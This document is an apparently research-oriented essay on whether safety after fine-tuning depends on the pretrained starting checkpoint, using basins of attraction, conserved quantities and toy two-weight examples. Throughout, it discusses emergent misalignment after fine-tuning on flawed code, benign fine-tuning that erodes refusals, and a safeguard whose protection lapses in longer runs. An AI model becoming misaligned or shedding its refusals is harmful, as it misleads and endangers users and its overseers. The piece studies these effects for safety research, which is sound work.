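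The models pretrained on more misaligned examples also learned the narrow behaviour more thoroughly, but that does not explain the whole increase. Misalignment in other settings still rose from 20% to 37% of the level in the setting used for fine-tuning. So pretraining changed how far the effects of the same fine-tuning generalised, at least for a hard task in a very small model. The "misaligned" answers had no harmful meaning, so the result may not carry over to malicious behaviour in a chatbot.

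A similar test with natural language would need several models pretrained on the same data with different seeds, like the ones that Chang, Kuo and colleagues found to have different weaknesses to jailbreaks. Experimenters could fine-tune each model on flawed code with several seeds. If the results varied much more between pretraining runs than between fine-tuning seeds, the starting checkpoint would have to be the cause, because the models would all have the same size, design and data.

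## Where training does not behave like a system with attractors

If fine-tuning results varied much more between pretraining runs than between fine-tuning seeds, it would show that the outcome depends on the starting checkpoint. A basin of attraction also requires that the rule updating the state stay the same and that the state eventually settle into an attractor. Training only partly meets these two conditions.

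### What carries over

Gradient descent is an iterated map, and some results about such maps apply to real networks. In a simple valley, it settles only if the sharpness (the steepest curvature of the loss) is below 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, used all the training examples in every step and found that sharpness rose to 2/η, then hovered at or just above it. The loss rose and fell from step to step but kept falling over longer periods. When they cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300, which raised the limit from 200 to 300, sharpness immediately began to climb again and stopped only at the new limit. With small random batches, sharpness does not level off at any particular value.

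Farid found the same edge of stability in a one-block transformer. In 144 successful runs, the final sharpness was between 1.00 and 1.21 times the limit. None of the runs settled on a fixed point. At the lowest learning rates, the loss rose and fell slightly on alternate steps while slowly decreasing overall.

Neural network training can have fractal boundaries too. In *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, Sohl-Dickstein (2024) repeatedly trained a network with 16 hidden neurons from the same starting weights, changing only the learning rates of its two layers. Some combinations trained successfully and others made the loss explode. The boundary between them kept showing new detail through about 50 doublings of magnification, and it was fractal in all six set-ups he tried.

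However, Sohl-Dickstein's pictures mostly map training settings rather than starting weights. They also separate runs that work from runs that fail, and a developer would discard the failures. He chose by hand which regions to magnify, and he expects other stretches of the boundary to be smooth. According to Farid, it is still an open question whether transformers trained with the usual optimisers have such a boundary.

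Farid's review also grades how well each concept from dynamics is established for training. "Proved" means proved in a simplified model, and "measured" means observed in trained networks.

| Concept | What it corresponds to in training | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating cycle | Gradient descent alternates between two states | Proved |
| Conserved quantity | Symmetries keep certain quantities constant, until finite steps change them | Proved |
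| Escape through noise | Random batches knock a model out of a minimum | Proved |
| Limit of stability | Sharpness stays near 2/η | Measured |
| Fractal boundary | Settings that train lie next to settings that diverge | Measured |
| Basin of attraction | The minimum reached depends on learning rate and batch size | Measured |

The evidence in the last row covers learning rates and batch sizes, so it does not show that two pretrained checkpoints lie in different basins. None of the entries for training concerns safety, and the list does not include riddled basins.

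### One valley, many end points

A network with two weights shows how the idea of an attractor can break down. It multiplies its input by x and then by y, and training should make the output equal the input. The loss is

L = (xy − 1)²/2

Every pair of weights with xy = 1 has zero loss. These pairs form a curved valley floor where both weights are positive, and a mirror image of it where both are negative. Gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, moves the weights by

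dx/dt = −(xy − 1)y

dy/dt = −(xy − 1)x

If we multiply the first equation by 2x and the second by 2y and subtract, the right-hand sides cancel, so x² − y² stays constant during training. *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (2023) notes that this holds for any training data.

A run that starts at (2, 0) has x² − y² = 4 and keeps that value, so it ends near (2.06, 0.49). A run that starts at (1, 0) ends near (1.27, 0.79). More training will never bring them together. The network halfway between the two end points has a loss of only about 0.002, and a path along the valley floor connects them with zero loss. The result therefore depends on the starting point even though both end points lie in the same valley with no real barrier between them.

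Under the strict definition, this valley contains no attractor. A single point on the floor doesn't qualify, because runs that start beside it end at neighbouring points. The whole floor doesn't qualify either, because it stretches to infinity and an attractor must be bounded. Under Milnor's looser definition, any stretch of the floor would count, so the number of attractors would depend on how someone divided the floor.

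The same landscape does have one true basin boundary, the line x + y = 0. A run that starts at (−1, 0) ends near (−1.27, −0.79), and the straight line from there to (1.27, 0.79) crosses a barrier of 0.5. But the networks at both points return their input unchanged, so the two basins lead to identical behaviour.

Large networks have far more of this redundancy, and Yao and colleagues explain that good solutions therefore tend to form continuous sets instead of isolated points. Conserved quantities may not determine where in such a set a run ends. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) gives the example of a network made of two 2-by-2 matrices. Its weights can change in four independent ways without changing its function, but it has only three independent conserved quantities. Two runs can therefore have the same values for all three and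 still end at different minima.

### Larger steps change where runs end

Real training takes finite steps, and each step multiplies x² − y² by 1 − η²(xy − 1)². At a learning rate of 0.01, this factor is so close to 1 that the runs end almost where gradient flow would take them. At 0.6, the run from (2, 0) overshoots the valley several times and ends near (1.03, 0.97). The run from (1, 0) ends near (1.16, 0.86), so the run that started with the larger x ends with the smaller one.

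Farid gives a more extreme case, with a learning rate of 0.95 and a start near (1.6, 0.4). The sharpness at the start is 2.74, above the limit of 2.11. The loss jumps tenfold within two steps, and the run then settles in a flatter part of the valley, where the sharpness is 2.01.

Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, derived the exact learning rate above which a run stops converging. For a start at (2, 0), their formula gives about 0.83. Close to the critical value, an arbitrarily small change in the starting weights can send the run to a minimum arbitrarily far along the valley, or to the saddle point at the origin. If the loss also penalises large weights, the boundary between starts that converge and starts that diverge becomes fractal, with an estimated dimension of 1.249. In a plane, that gives an uncertainty exponent of about 0.75, so outcomes near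 this boundary are much easier to predict than outcomes in a riddled basin.

Both kinds of sensitivity appear near the largest learning rate that still works. With small steps in the same valley, the end point varies smoothly with the starting point.

### The rule changes during training

The landscape so far had a fixed loss, but fine-tuning changes the loss. Suppose new data require the network to double its input. The loss becomes (xy − 2)²/2, and the old valley floor becomes a slope. Every model on it starts to move, and the old basins no longer predict where the models go. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, fine-tuning on 100 ordinary instructions undid safety training. The loss on those instructions had no term that rewarded refusals, so nothing in it required the model to stay in the old safe region.

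In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer and colleagues point out that the directions that matter for safety also rotate as the weights move, so a direction that was harmless at the start may not stay harmless. Some defences measure the sensitive directions once and then block movement along them. Springer and colleagues argue that such defences would have to repeat the measurement throughout fine-tuning.

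Even within one stage, the update rule rarely stays fixed, because developers change the learning rate on a schedule and each step uses different data. Farid warns that some theorems about classical systems therefore don't apply to training unchanged. In the valley, the minimum at (2.06, 0.49) has a sharpness of 4.47. A model can't settle there at a learning rate of 0.6, where the sharpness limit is 3.3, but it can at 0.1, where the limit is 20. If a schedule lowers the rate from 0.6 to 0.1, training from the same weights can end at different points depending on whether the run reaches those weights early or late. A basin then depends on the current step and the rest of the schedule, as well as on the loss.

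Optimisers with momentum add another complication, because the state of training then includes a memory of earlier gradients as well as the weights. *Keep the Momentum* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2024) shows that momentum also removes many conserved quantities. The two-weight valley had only one, x² − y², and with momentum it has none. Networks with the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, have one conserved quantity per hidden neuron under gradient flow and none with momentum. So an argument that training must preserve some trace of the starting weights may hold for gradient flow but fail for the optimiser a developer uses.

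### Runs stop before they settle

An attractor describes where a system ends up after unlimited time, but a fine-tuning run may last only 40 steps. Many schedules also lower the learning rate to zero, which stops the model wherever it is. In the single valley L(x) = x²/2, a marble that starts at 1 stops at about 0.82, still far from the bottom at 0, if the learning rate falls evenly from 0.01 to zero over 40 steps.

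Adding a penalty on large weights (weight decay) gives the two-weight valley an attractor on each side. With a penalty of 0.01(x² + y²)/2, x² − y² slowly shrinks to zero, and every run that starts with x + y above zero approaches the point (0.995, 0.995). But at a learning rate of 0.1, x² − y² takes about 350 steps to halve. A run of 43 updates, the length of Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, would reduce it by only 8%, so the models would still differ almost as much as they would without an attractor.

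Stopping early also affects which models look safe. In one of Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base showed no significant emergent misalignment until after step 36 of 40. If that run had been 10% shorter, it would have counted as unaffected. Some runs that counted as unaffected might have become misaligned with more training.

*BLOCK-EM* (2026) tests a safeguard against emergent misalignment that restricts certain internal features of the model during fine-tuning. The safeguard worked in the standard runs, which made one pass through the data while the learning rate fell to zero. In longer runs at a constant learning rate, the misalignment eventually came back, so the safe model after one pass was at a temporary stage of training rather than a stable endpoint.

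### Safety can drift while the loss stands still

In the two-weight valley, the weights can move along the floor without changing the loss. If the network also uses x for a second task that the training data don't cover, this movement can change its behaviour on that task.

Random variation in the data is enough to cause such a drift. Suppose the target for xy is 0.5 in half the examples and 1.5 in the other half, in random order. The average is still 1, so the model stays near the same floor, but every step has some error and therefore shrinks x² − y² slightly. At a learning rate of 0.01, a model that starts at (2.06, 0.49) takes about 27,000 steps to halve that difference. By then x has fallen to about 1.55, while the average loss has changed by only about 1%.

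Halving the learning rate would make this drift take four times as many steps. Luo and colleagues measured the same relation in small transformers that slowly lost the ability to interpret grammar rules they no longer used. The match doesn't prove the mechanism is the same, but it shows how noise can erase something learned in pretraining without visibly changing the loss.

Alignment can also change late in a much shorter run. Schreiber and Goldstein cite Arnold and Lörch (2025), who divided the changes during harmful fine-tuning into phases. Alignment made up only about 3% of the total change in behaviour, and it deteriorated last, after the changes in style and persona had peaked. Schreiber and Goldstein likewise found that models learned most of the coding task before they became misaligned. Neither group showed that the loss had stopped falling, so this is weaker evidence for drift at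 constant loss than the toy example might suggest.

### What a difference between checkpoints can prove

The runs from (2, 0) and (1, 0) reach different weights without a basin boundary between them. The same could be true of two pretrained checkpoints whose safety scores differ after identical fine-tuning, so a difference in scores is good evidence of path dependence but not of separate basins.

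A shared low-loss basin does not prove equal safety either. Let xy stand for how strongly a model refuses harmful requests, with 1 for full refusal. The models at (2.06, 0.49) and (1.27, 0.79) both refuse fully, and almost no barrier separates them. If both are then trained on data that push xy towards 0, xy changes at a rate proportional to x² + y², which is 4.47 for the first model and 2.24 for the second. At a learning rate of 0.01, the first loses half of its refusal strength in about 16 steps and the second in about 40. Before this training, both models would have the same safety test score and the same loss.

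The absence of a barrier between two networks also doesn't prove that they share a basin, though researchers often infer this. Kwok and colleagues point out that a barrier shows that two networks lie in different convex (bowl-shaped) regions of the loss, but concluding that networks without a barrier share a region requires extra assumptions, which the paper explicitly adopts. Even then, the region describes the loss on the data they measured, and refusals may depend on something else.

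### Basins for short runs

These concepts are arguably still useful without infinite time or a formal attractor, because a developer wants to know whether a model will be safe when the run ends. Naval engineers had a similar problem, which Rainey and Thompson addressed with a capsize chart that counts ships that capsize before their rolling settles.

Farid recommends finite-time versions of attractors and related concepts for the passage of a signal through a model's layers, which also has a small, fixed number of steps. For fine-tuning, a finite-time basin could be the set of starting checkpoints

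B = { θ₀ : S(θ_T) ≤ c }

Here θ_T is the model after T steps of a fixed training recipe, S is its attack success rate, and c is the highest rate the developer will accept. The recipe must include the data, the learning-rate schedule and the optimiser's initial state. With random batches, the same starting checkpoint can produce a safe model on one run and an unsafe model on another, so experimenters would need to run several seeds from each checkpoint and report the probability that the resulting model is safe.

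This definition avoids most of the problems above, but a list of safe and unsafe starts would not reveal why they differ. For that, experimenters would have to measure how training changes the distance between two models. In the two-weight valley, the starts at (2, 0) and (1, 0) are 1 apart, and gradient flow leaves them 0.84 apart however long it runs. With weight decay, the distance eventually shrinks to zero. Across the line x + y = 0, starts that are almost identical end far apart. So three kinds of result are possible as T grows:

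- If the distance shrinks towards zero, the models are approaching a common end point.
- If it levels off, some direction is neutral, and the starting difference will last.
- If very close starts separate widely and stay apart, there may be a boundary between them.

The distance should be between behaviours as well as between weights, since models with very different weights can act the same. The behavioural distance should use graded scores, such as the probability of refusing, because pass-or-fail scoring can make a gradual change look abrupt.

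For small perturbations, a standard summary is the finite-time Lyapunov exponent, the average rate of separation per step:

Λ = (1/T) ln( d_T / d_0 )

where d₀ and d_T are the distances before and after T steps. One value of Λ would not be enough for fine-tuning, because the separation that Kwok and colleagues measured did not grow exponentially. A thousandfold increase in the initial noise hardly changed the final distance, so the logarithm in the formula is larger by nearly 7 for the smaller noise. Experimenters would have to report Λ for several run lengths and several sizes of perturbation.

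They would also need to test how the finished models respond to more training, because models with equal safety scores can differ in how well they resist change. A simple method would be to give every finished model the same short benign fine-tuning and measure its refusals again. In the valley, this second test would distinguish the two models that scored the same on the first.
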